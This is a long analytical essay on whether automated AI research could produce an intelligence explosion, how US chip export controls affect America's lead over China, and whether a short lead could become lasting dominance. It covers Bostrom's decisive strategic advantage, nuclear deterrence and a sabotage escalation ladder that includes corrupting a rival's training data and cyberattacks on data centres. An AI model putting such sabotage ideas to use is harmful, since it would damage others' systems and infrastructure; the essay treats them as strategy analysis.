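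Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Forethought is a research organisation, and its researchers Eth and Davidson put r between 1 and 4. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares this with other estimates, including his own:

| Evidence | Central estimate of r | Range |
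|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Efficiency at fixed tasks, mainly in running language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Most central estimates of r are above 1, but nearly all the ranges include values below 1. Tadepalli, who works at the research organisation GovAI, estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff at leading laboratories about 2.4-fold. The natural logarithms of these factors are 0.92 and 0.86, so r = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07.

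The efficiency figure is very uncertain. Epoch AI's best guess is that software progress makes training ten times more efficient each year, which would put r at about 2.7. Gundlach and colleagues' work on past innovations, one of the sources Tadepalli combines, implies an r of only about 0.1 if we count just the gains that don't depend on larger training runs. Those gains may be more relevant here, since a software-driven explosion has to happen with a fixed stock of chips.

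Tadepalli adds another condition, that AI must learn to do new kinds of research task quickly enough. Otherwise, the tasks that still require people will hold up the rest. Running more copies of the AI doesn't solve this problem. Tadepalli doubts that any number of first-year students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. Tadepalli uses this estimate to measure how fast AI takes over new tasks, and calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that only people could do until then.

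He then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. AI took over tasks fast enough in 85% of them, efficiency grew fast enough in 56%, and both conditions held in 49%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. The simulations are more useful for showing which inputs matter most. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fifth with the fastest.

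### Do experiments need too many chips?

Tadepalli's model counts the chips that run AI researchers, but not the chips those researchers need for experiments. Critics of the explosion idea think experiments are the bottleneck. A million AI researchers could propose many improvements, but they would still have to train models to find out which ones work.

Others reply that more research labour can make up for fewer experiments, because researchers can design them better, choose the most informative ones and learn from small models. Whitfill and Wu tested this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. The more easily one can replace the other, the more a laboratory should have shifted its budget towards computing power. They estimated

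ln(research compute / staff) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily the two replace each other. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a lack of compute. If it is below 1, they eventually have too few experiments to work on. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

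Whitfill and Wu's basic estimate of σ was 2.58, which favours an explosion. But frontier models had also grown, so a realistic experiment needed more compute than before. When they allowed for this, their estimate fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers can't replace experiments at all.

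The data are too limited to show which estimate is right. There were only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every laboratory's research compute was always a third of its training compute. The adjusted estimate is especially sensitive to that assumption, because a fixed ratio means that the number of frontier-sized experiments a laboratory could run never changes.

An intermediate case, in which labour and experiments matter equally, gives a sense of the stakes:

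research speed = √(researchers × compute for experiments)

Ten times as many researchers with the same chips make research 3.2 times as fast. If a country has as many researchers as its rival but only a seventh of the compute for experiments, its research is 2.6 times slower. If AI does the research and the country can also run only a seventh as many AI researchers, its research is seven times slower.

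If chips limit experiments, compute denial becomes more effective, because a follower can't make up for its shortage with more or smarter AI researchers. The leader would also be less likely to have an intelligence explosion, so its lead would be harder to overcome but less likely to compound. If chips don't limit experiments, an intelligence explosion is more plausible, and a chip shortage still limits how many AI researchers the follower can run.

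### How much AI speeds up AI research in 2026

For the most detailed study so far, METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main finding that, since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability scale have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

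Other ways of analysing the scores give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current speed-up and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Most of the gain comes from AI assisting researchers. According to Globaia's summary of the study, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training.

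Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic also has a commercial interest in seeming to improve quickly, although METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of the company's models.

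Part of the acceleration may have had causes other than AI assistance. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found in April that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and attributed this to reasoning models. METR also thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

Doubling the pace of AI progress requires making researchers much more than twice as productive, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but didn't take part in the study. Models improve through more training compute as well as better software, so if AI speeds up only the software, software has to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding software improvements takes experiments as well as labour. If both matter equally, as in the square-root formula, researchers have to become four to nine times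 as productive.

Cotra's rough estimate raises this to about ten because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that in March the median of 130 research employees had estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much. The company thought even that was somewhat too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

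If Anthropic now improves at twice its old pace and Chinese laboratories still improve at that old pace, the time they need to reach its current level grows by a month every month. The public figures don't show this growth. On Raschka's measure, the gap shrank by about a month between Kimi K3 and its successor. Chinese laboratories may also be using AI to speed up their research, or copying may be offsetting the American gains.

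But Raschka's measure is backward-looking, so it is a poor test of whether a lead is widening. When the leader speeds up, it covers the same difference in scores in fewer months, so the backward-looking gap shrinks even if the follower will need longer to catch up. A widening lead would show up first in the forward-looking gap, which analysts have to forecast, and in unreleased models, which they can't test.

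### If the acceleration stalls

Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic also considers a stall unlikely, but it describes several ways one could happen. One is that larger training runs may not teach models to decide which problems are worth working on. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course, and Mythos Preview proposed a better next step in 64% of them. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, Anthropic's models did better only about 20% of the time. A Claude model judged the suggestions in both tests.

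Any work that still depends on people limits the total speed-up. If AI does 90% of the work instantly and people take as long as before to do the other 10%, research becomes ten times as fast and can't get any faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into this limit, as human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing much more code.

If progress stops altogether at some level of capability, the follower catches up. Suppose the leader in the earlier example is six months ahead and stops one month before T, when it is seven times as capable as the follower. If the follower continues along its curve, the ratio falls to four after three months, two after five months and one after six. The sevenfold advantage therefore lasts no longer than any other six-month lead.

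A leader that stops accelerating may still improve quickly. Suppose that three months before T, when the ratio is three, the leader starts growing at a steady 40% or so a month. The follower keeps accelerating until it reaches the same level six months later, and then grows at the same steady rate. By then the ratio has risen to 7.4. After that, both the ratio and the six-month lead stay constant.

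The lead in months can even grow if both sides slow down on the same date, for example because a disaster cuts the world's supply of chips. A follower that is 90 ideas behind needs about five weeks to reach the leader's current position if it finds 900 ideas a year, but a year if it finds only 90.

The cause of a stall also determines whether compute denial still helps. If further progress requires a new idea, the follower can catch up while both sides look for it, and whoever finds it probably won't keep it secret for long. If the leader has run out of chips, a follower with a seventh as many will probably stall at a lower level. Compute denial could then preserve the capability gap for as long as China's chip shortage lasts, even though neither side is advancing much.

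## Could a short lead become lasting dominance?

A lead of months could become lasting dominance only if AI made industry, not just research, grow many times faster than it ever has. The leader would also have to keep its technology from spreading, overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons and protect its data centres from sabotage before anyone caught up. The closest historical precedent, the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, lasted four years and did not give the United States control over the Soviet Union.

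### Bostrom's argument about timing

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other superiority sufficient for "complete world domination". He asks whether a single AI project could gain such an advantage, and whether the project would use it to create a singleton, his term for one global authority strong enough to solve every major coordination problem.

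Bostrom's answer depends mainly on how the lag between rival projects compares with the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a summary of the relevant chapter, notes that in Bostrom's historical examples the runner-up was a few months to a few years behind. If the takeoff lasts a week, a project with a six-month lead finishes before any rival begins. If it lasts 20 years, rivals go through it almost together and none gets far ahead. If it lasts months or a few years, either outcome is possible. Because progress accelerates, a rival that has begun its takeoff may still be far behind when the leader finishes.

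Paul Christiano disagrees in the same post. He argues that new technologies usually spread because an invention earns more when more people use it, so a small group normally sells what it has and the rest of the world overtakes it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. But the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to invest an average of about $160 billion each in 2026. At that scale, a 60-fold increase would produce the same output, which is still a huge jump but no longer looks absurd.

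Grace adds that AI could become more capable than all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, if many groups controlled the copies. In 2026, several competing American companies sell access to models of similar ability, which is much closer to Grace's case than to a single project gaining a large lead.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) explores whether the leading AI country could come to dominate without a war, by growing until everyone else was economically insignificant.

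Economies have recently grown at a roughly exponential rate, doubling about every 30 years, so a larger economy doesn't pull further ahead in proportion. Davidson expects this to end once AI and robots can do all mental and physical work. A country could then spend its output on building more workers, who would produce more output, and growth would keep getting faster. He models each country's output at time t as

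Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is the country's output at the start and k is a constant that sets the pace. On this curve an economy's growth rate is k times its output, so a country with twice the output also grows twice as fast. Suppose that one economy starts with 60% of world output and the other with 40%, and that the larger one initially grows at 10% a year:

| Years from the start | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
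|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The smaller economy follows the larger one's growth curve exactly five years behind. As with AI capability on an accelerating curve, the difference in size grows rapidly while the lag stays at five years. If the larger economy levelled off, the smaller one would catch up five years later.

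Davidson suggests that the leader could prevent this by claiming new resources while it was ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that took most of the solar system's energy while it produced 90% of world output would keep its advantage even after rivals matched its technology. He doesn't know whether a country with 60% of output could take much more than 60% of those resources.

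Davidson calls the essay speculative and acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth dramatically. He estimates that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to reach 99% of world output. He thinks that in the long run it could double within weeks.

### Trade, missing machines and copying

Countries that trade with each other share the benefits of each other's growth, so a large trading bloc can outgrow a large country. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If the countries that produce the other 75% traded among themselves, they would outgrow it. To avoid this, the leader needs more than half of world output, on its own or with partners.

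Davidson thinks AI might enable the United States to produce most of the world's output, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output started at 25% of the world total and grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would be 200 / 275, or 73%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

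But no country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover how ASML builds its lithography machines before it could make more advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden break in trade might cut every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would keep its share, so it might accept the loss or threaten a break to get better terms. He expects the loss to be brief if output is already doubling at least once a year. But in his equation, cutting output to a third triples the time left until growth explodes. One month would become three months, while two years would become six, giving rivals four more years to respond.

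Davidson is less sure how to answer the objection that followers can copy the leader. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades because they could adopt technologies that others had paid to invent. A buyer can take a robot apart and study it, and a company that sells access to its AI gives rivals material to train on.

Selling AI abroad would also be very profitable. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, and AI that can't do physical work is worth more to those who have them. Davidson describes American AI telling German workers how to make advanced robots with German machines. The robots would then be in Germany, where they could build the next generation. To prevent this, Washington would have to stop American companies from making very valuable sales, while Chinese companies took the customers.

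He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is a coalition of the United States and its allies that extends today's controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. In another version, a small group takes power in a coup and can forbid sales that a democracy would allow.

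This would give compute denial a much larger purpose than adding three months to a lead. But the coalition would have to withhold more than chips. Chinese laboratories now learn the main ideas behind new American models within months and gain perhaps three to five months from distillation, so present policy falls far short of the blockade that Davidson's argument requires.

A coalition might also be hard to hold together. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the winners can do the same to the remaining 25. Allies who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. He replies that a shared ideology such as democracy could keep the bloc together, and that a single country wouldn't have this problem because its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away.

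### Could one company do it in six months?

A company can coordinate more easily than a country, and Davidson considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI. Then, before a rival developed equally good AI, it would have to build more physical capital, such as factories, machines and robots, than everyone else has. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion of capital and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months.

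If everyone else's capital stayed the same, the doubling time the company would need is

doubling time = lead / log₂($400 trillion / starting capital)

| Starting capital | Lead | Average doubling time needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 9 months | 32 days |
| $1 trillion | 6 months | 21 days |
| $250 billion | 6 months | 17 days |
| $250 billion | 3 months | 9 days |

Davidson estimates a doubling time of about a year for the period just after AI can do all human work. At that pace, a company with $1 trillion would need a lead of more than eight and a half years.

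Daniel Kokotajlo, who had argued in 2019 that gradual progress could still produce a decisive advantage, thought Davidson was much too worried about copying. In their online discussion of the essay, he repeated his earlier point that leaks and copying would speed up less than research. If AI made the leader's progress 100 times as fast, a German engineer would still need months to understand a new American machine, which would be obsolete by then. There would also be fewer secrets for people to leak once AI did the research.

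Davidson replied that the copiers would have AI too, so copying should speed up about as much as inventing. Kokotajlo answered that their AI would be far worse. In *AI 2027*, when the leader's algorithmic progress is 100 times as fast as normal, a project six months behind doesn't yet have AI as good at research as the best people. Davidson accepted that this was a big advantage and estimated that a six-month lead in such an intelligence explosion might be equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each of them much smarter and thinking four times as fast.

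The main disagreement was about what happens when software progress slows. Davidson expects rivals to obtain equally good AI soon afterwards, and if factories then take years to multiply, the rivals have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expects rapid growth in software and in industry to overlap. He thinks the leader could have more than half of the world's useful physical capital by the time rivals had closed a six-month gap in AI.

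Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagreed about whether the leader could do without other companies. ASML could refuse to share its knowledge for a low price, wait six months and deal with the next AI company instead. Kokotajlo thought the leader could buy ASML, hack it, hire away its staff or pay its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson replied that much of ASML's knowledge is in people's heads or on computers that aren't connected to the internet, and that starting again from the suppliers would take many months. He was more persuaded by the argument that the leader might sabotage its rivals, because ASML would then have no other AI company to wait for.

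The discussion partly changed Davidson's mind. He had started counting when AI first matched people, but decided it made more sense to start when the rapid improvement in software ended, since the leader would by then have better AI and more experience with robots. The most plausible case he found was a company with a six-month lead, $250 billion of physical capital and robots that doubled in number in a month at first and then faster. He would still bet against it. A constant one-month doubling time would turn $250 billion into only $16 trillion in six months, so the company would depend heavily on the doubling getting faster. But it might need less than $400 trillion if old factories lost most of their value in the new economy.

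Kokotajlo argued that even a small country such as Israel could outgrow the world with a six-month lead, provided that nobody attacked or blockaded it. His first version assumed that Israel had 5% of the world's AI compute and the United States had more than ten times as much. He withdrew that version because he thought the United States would catch up quickly. So even on his view, a large enough advantage in chips can overcome a six-month lead.

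Neither forecast draws on direct evidence of how fast robots could build more robots, and the two differ mostly on that point. A six-month lead gives little advantage if the number of robots doubles every year. It might give a large advantage if the number doubles every two weeks, but no industry has come close to growing that fast.

### Would nuclear weapons prevent domination?

Davidson deliberately left out military responses, which Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, wrote to him were the main obstacle to dominance. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country because both could answer an attack with nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy argued that economic size used to determine how well a state could resist coercion, but that it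 matters much less once a state has a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate devastatingly after a nuclear attack.

Davidson conceded that he should have addressed this. He replied that a country with such a large economic lead would also gain a large technological lead, which would probably let it disable its rivals' nuclear forces at some point. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner describes how that might happen. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage weapons on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a couple of years would be enough, and perhaps months if AI improved extremely quickly.

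The attacker would have to destroy nearly everything at once. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one. The probability of destroying all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The attacker would need a 99.99% chance against each launcher to have a 99% chance of destroying them all. Missile defence could stop some of the surviving missiles, but a single warhead that got through could destroy a city.

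Winter-Levy made a fuller case with Nikita Lalwani, a former technology director at the White House National Security Council. In a 2026 interview, summarized in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, they said that even a country with a massive lead in AI couldn't fully impose its will on a rival with a secure second strike. They allowed that AI might one day undermine that security, and considered this possibility more important than AI's effect on economies or conventional forces.

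Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that nuclear-armed states can still face coercion and intense competition. The United States could use a lead in AI to take markets from China, break into its networks or win over its allies without provoking a nuclear war. Those gains would be substantial, but they fall well short of the dominance Bostrom meant.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons would only delay an AI leader's dominance. A threatened country would have to keep making its forces harder to destroy, and without comparable AI it would eventually fail to keep up. This may be right about a lead that lasts for decades. But a country that is six months behind needs its existing submarines and missiles to protect it for only six months. To disable them in that time, the leader would have to invent, build, test and deploy new weapon systems, and it could hardly test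 an attack on a nuclear arsenal in realistic conditions. The objection that nuclear deterrence would prevent dominance is therefore strongest against leads of the length that chip controls could plausibly add.

### The American atomic monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from its first test on 16 July 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949, a lead of 49 months. For much of that time it had very few of them, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993):

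| Year | American bombs |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |
| 1950 | 299 |

Whether this was a decisive strategic advantage is disputed. One commenter on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an online discussion, suggests that the United States probably had one and could have stopped the Soviet programme, but chose not to. A reader of Grace's summary objected that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it. The objection is persuasive for 1947, when the United States had 13 bombs, and weaker for 1949, when it had 170, though by then the Soviet Union was testing its own.

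The monopoly frightened Soviet leaders but didn't make them obedient. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, explains that they hinted in 1947 that they already had the bomb, to discourage an American attack, and kept quiet about their first test because they needed time to build more bombs. Yet they rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy, tightened their hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin in 1948. The United States broke the blockade by flying in supplies.

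American leaders also had no clear strategy for when and how to use their growing nuclear stockpile, according to The Past's *The ultimate arms race*. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union, but the United States didn't adopt the idea. Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, finds that throughout the Cold War the Soviet Union eventually matched every American technical advance, and the United States could neither sustain its superiority nor exploit it.

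American officials also didn't know how long their nuclear monopoly would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, told the Senate in November 1945 that a secret Soviet programme would probably take 15 to 20 years to build a bomb. In September 1948 the CIA thought the first Soviet test would most likely come in mid-1953. It came in August 1949.

Groves was confident partly because he controlled the supply of uranium. His trust held 97% of the world's known uranium, Gordin reports, and the shortage significantly slowed the Soviet programme. The United States now does something similar with chips. Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, explains in *David Holloway’s Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) how the Soviet Union overcame the uranium shortage. Soviet scientists found 100 tonnes of uranium oxide hidden in Germany, which reportedly saved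 them a year on their first reactor. In 1946 prospectors discovered large deposits in the Soviet-occupied zone. By 1951 the programme involved more than 600,000 people, around half of them searching for or mining uranium.

Uranium turned out to be fairly common once governments searched for it, so the United States could not keep control of the supply. Making advanced chips, by contrast, requires machines that China can't yet build, so chip controls are more durable than Groves's control of uranium. But Groves also believed that his rivals lacked the industry they needed, and he underestimated how much Stalin would sacrifice to build it.

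Soviet spying shortened the American nuclear monopoly, but nobody knows exactly by how much. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates that spying saved Soviet scientists about two years. Holloway thinks the Soviet Union's excellent physicists could have built a bomb without it, though more slowly. If two years is right, the monopoly would otherwise have lasted until about August 1951, when the United States had between 299 and 438 bombs. Those extra years would have been the most useful of the monopoly, because American bomb production was growing quickly by then.

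The estimate of two years may be too high, however. Stolen designs saved the Soviet physicists work, but a lack of uranium and factories was the main cause of delay. Spies also achieved little until leaders were ready to act. A British report showing that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but nobody used it for about a year, partly because the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected a trap.

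The bombing of Hiroshima changed the Soviet bomb project more than any stolen document did. In May 1945 the project's leaders had asked for only about 400 more people for the main laboratory. After the bombing, Stalin made the bomb the country's top priority and told the project's chief scientist to spare no expense. The United States had given its rival a strong reason to catch up by showing what the bomb could do.

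### Sabotage before the lead pays off

A rival can try to stop the leader instead of catching up. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a country that feared AI-enabled domination would act before it happened. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI at the time, which sold services to AI developers and the American military.

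They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each country holds back from a bid for dominance because it expects the others to disable the project. They expect a rival to escalate in steps:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a developer's internal messages |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupting training data so that the finished model disappoints |
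| Open cyberattack | Shutting down a data centre's cooling or power |
| Physical attack | Firing missiles at a data centre |
| Wider conflict | Threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI |

Covert sabotage is attractive because training runs often go wrong anyway, so a developer might not notice the interference. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Protecting a data centre would be slow and expensive. They estimate that an underground one takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and a rival could sabotage it during construction. They therefore think an American "Manhattan Project" for AI, in a desert compound easily visible to satellites, would provoke attacks instead of securing a monopoly.

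Their historical precedents only partly support this. Besides Russell's proposal, they cite American plans in the early 1960s to cripple China's nuclear programme. In both cases the United States held back, although its target had no atomic bombs yet. A Chinese missile strike on an American data centre would be much riskier, because the United States has nuclear weapons. Hacking and bribery are more plausible, since the victim might not be able to prove who was responsible.

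A standoff of this kind also requires each side to know what the other is doing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that the threat of sabotage keeps the peace only while rivals can see and disrupt each other's projects. They probably can as long as frontier training needs many thousands of chips, but that may change. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* points out that American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. AI research leaves no such trace, and DeepSeek's progress surprised the US government. A government could therefore fail to notice a rival's dangerous lead, or attack a rival it wrongly believed had one.

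The possibility of sabotage changes how long a lead has to be. Suppose that the leader needs P months to make its position secure, that the rival will catch up in L months, and that it can seriously disrupt the leader's project in S months. The leader succeeds only if

P < the smaller of L and S

Denying a rival computing power lengthens the leader's lead but doesn't lengthen the time the rival needs to mount an effective attack. If the rival can do that in four months, extending the lead from five months to eight doesn't give the leader any more time. An attack that set American research back by three months would also cancel roughly the whole three-month gain. Having several American companies close to the frontier offers some protection, because a rival would have to disrupt all of them to stop American progress.

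A visible lead that takes years to become lasting dominance is therefore the most dangerous kind to hold, because rivals have a reason to act and enough time to do it. Denying them chips may strengthen that reason, since a country that can't expect to catch up by building its own AI has more to gain from damaging someone else's.

A hidden lead would give rivals less warning, and AI companies use their best models privately for weeks or months before releasing them. So China might not know how far ahead the United States is, but it would have no reason to doubt that the United States was trying to stay ahead. The chip controls are public, satellites can watch the largest data centres, and American officials openly describe AI as a race they intend to win.

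## When do the gains from denial exceed its costs?

Denying a rival computing power is justified when the probability that the extra lead matters, multiplied by its value if it does, exceeds the costs. American controls probably add three months to the lead, which can be enough to justify them if very capable AI arrives within a few years. The controls are much harder to defend if it takes a decade, especially if they also help China build its own chip industry.

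### How value rises with length

Let L₀ be the lead without compute denial, L₁ the lead with it, and V(L) the value of a lead of length L if leads turn out to matter. If p is the probability that they do and C is the cost of denial, the policy is worth having when

p × [V(L₁) − V(L₀)] > C

The break-even probability is the cost of denial divided by the value of the extra lead, or C / [V(L₁) − V(L₀)]. If denial costs $50 billion and the extra lead would be worth $1 trillion, a supporter of denial has to believe there is at least a 5% chance that the extra lead will matter.

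A long lead can be very valuable even if the extra months gained through denial add nothing. Suppose denial doubles a lead from six months to 12. The values in this table are all illustrative, and only the last two rows use the same kind of steady scale.

| How value depends on the lead | Value at 6 months | Value at 12 months | Gain from denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it comes at 4 months | 100 | 100 | 0 |
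| All of it comes at 9 months | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| All of it comes at 18 months | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each month counts equally | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Value equals the capability ratio | 3.5 | 12.6 | 9.1 |

If a lead has value only once it reaches 18 months, denial gains nothing even though it doubles the lead. Denial also gains nothing if a four-month lead is enough, because the leader already had that much without it. Four months may be enough for companies that can patch their own software in that time.

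In the last row, capability means effective compute, which we assume grows 12.6-fold a year. A leader six months ahead has √12.6, or 3.5, times as much effective compute as the follower, and a leader a year ahead has 12.6 times as much. The first six months of lead raise the ratio by 2.5 and the next six raise it by 9.1, so extending a long lead is worth more than extending a short one. But nobody has shown that wealth or military power rises in proportion to effective compute.

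Applying this measure to the actual controls only recovers the ratio from which the three-month lead was calculated. The controls probably raised the American advantage in chips from a little under three to seven, a factor of about 2.7, which equals three months of growth at the newer rate of 50-fold a year. Someone who values a lead this way can ignore the months and ask what the United States gains from having seven times China's compute instead of not quite three.

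A government that believes the benefit of a lead comes all at once, at some threshold, usually won't know where that threshold is. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and 24 months, lengthening the lead from six months to 12 has a 25% chance of crossing it, and adding only three months has a 12.5% chance. Each added month in that range therefore has about the same expected value.

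### The lead has to exist at the right time

The extra lead gained by denying rivals computing power is worth something only if it exists when powerful AI arrives and lasts until the leader has used it. The International Center for Law & Economics contrasts Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who predicted "super powerful AI" by 2026 or 2027 and wants strong controls, with Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery and questions whether controls can work for a decade or longer.

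China's own chipmaking limits the gains from denial. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Chan told Congress that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, according to Reuters, though commercial use was probably years away.

Suppose export controls lengthen the lead by three months for the next five years, and the leader needs a year to use its lead. Powerful AI must then arrive within four years for the controls to help. If it arrives later, assume the controls shorten the lead by one month because they led China to develop its own chips sooner. If powerful AI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does, and the median forecast is m years away, the chance that it arrives within four years is 1 − 2^(−4/m).

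| Median forecast | Chance of arrival within four years | Average added lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 60% | 1.4 months |
| 10 years | 24% | about 0 |
| 20 years | 13% | −0.5 months |

On these assumptions, the controls shorten the average lead for anyone whose median forecast is more than about nine and a half years away. If the later loss were three months instead of one, that limit would fall to four years.

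New controls can also come too late, because they stop future purchases but leave a rival with the chips it already has. If powerful AI arrived next spring, the November rule on remote access would have done almost nothing. The rule would do the most good if powerful AI arrived after China's current chips became outdated but before Chinese factories could replace them.

### Lost sales and research money

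Nvidia earned $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Licensed chip sales to China made up $2.4 billion, or 2%, of that, and Nvidia's forecast includes no more such sales, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

Before the controls, China provided 20% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue. If it still did, and sales elsewhere were the same, Nvidia would have sold $28 billion to $38 billion of products there in the quarter. At the company's current margins, sales at that rate would add $70 billion to $95 billion a year to its operating profit.

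The true loss is probably much smaller, because Nvidia's customers want more chips than its suppliers can make. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) cites S&P Global's finding that factories, packaging plants and memory makers have struggled to keep up with demand for AI. Nvidia can usually sell a chip that can't go to China to another buyer, and it then loses only the difference in price. Beijing's own import limits would also have held down sales to China. The loss would grow if the shortage ended and left Nvidia with unsold chips.

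The US government also gives up some revenue. President Trump allowed H200 sales on condition that the United States receive 25% of the proceeds, or $600 million on sales of $2.4 billion.

Nvidia isn't cutting research for lack of Chinese customers. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the quarter through dividends and share buybacks, about three times its operating expenses of $9.2 billion, which include research. Its accounts therefore give little support to the argument, made by opponents of the controls, that lost sales leave American companies with less money for research.

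According to the International Center for Law & Economics, industry research suggests that the first two years of controls were very good for makers of chipmaking tools. These companies had once seemed more exposed, since some warned of a "death spiral". Allies also carry part of the risk. The Dutch company ASML made 29% of its sales in China in 2023, which gives the Netherlands a reason to resist tighter rules.

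Cloud companies are the latest to lose business. The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers delayed or cancelled after the November rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The final loss should be lower, because some of those customers will return once they have licences and the data centres can rent their chips to others.

### Retaliation, enforcement and influence

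China dominates the supply of rare earths, metals needed for the magnets in motors and missiles. Its shipments are still far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025, Reuters reports in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Washington wants Beijing to ease its export limits, and Beijing has promised to retaliate against new chip curbs.

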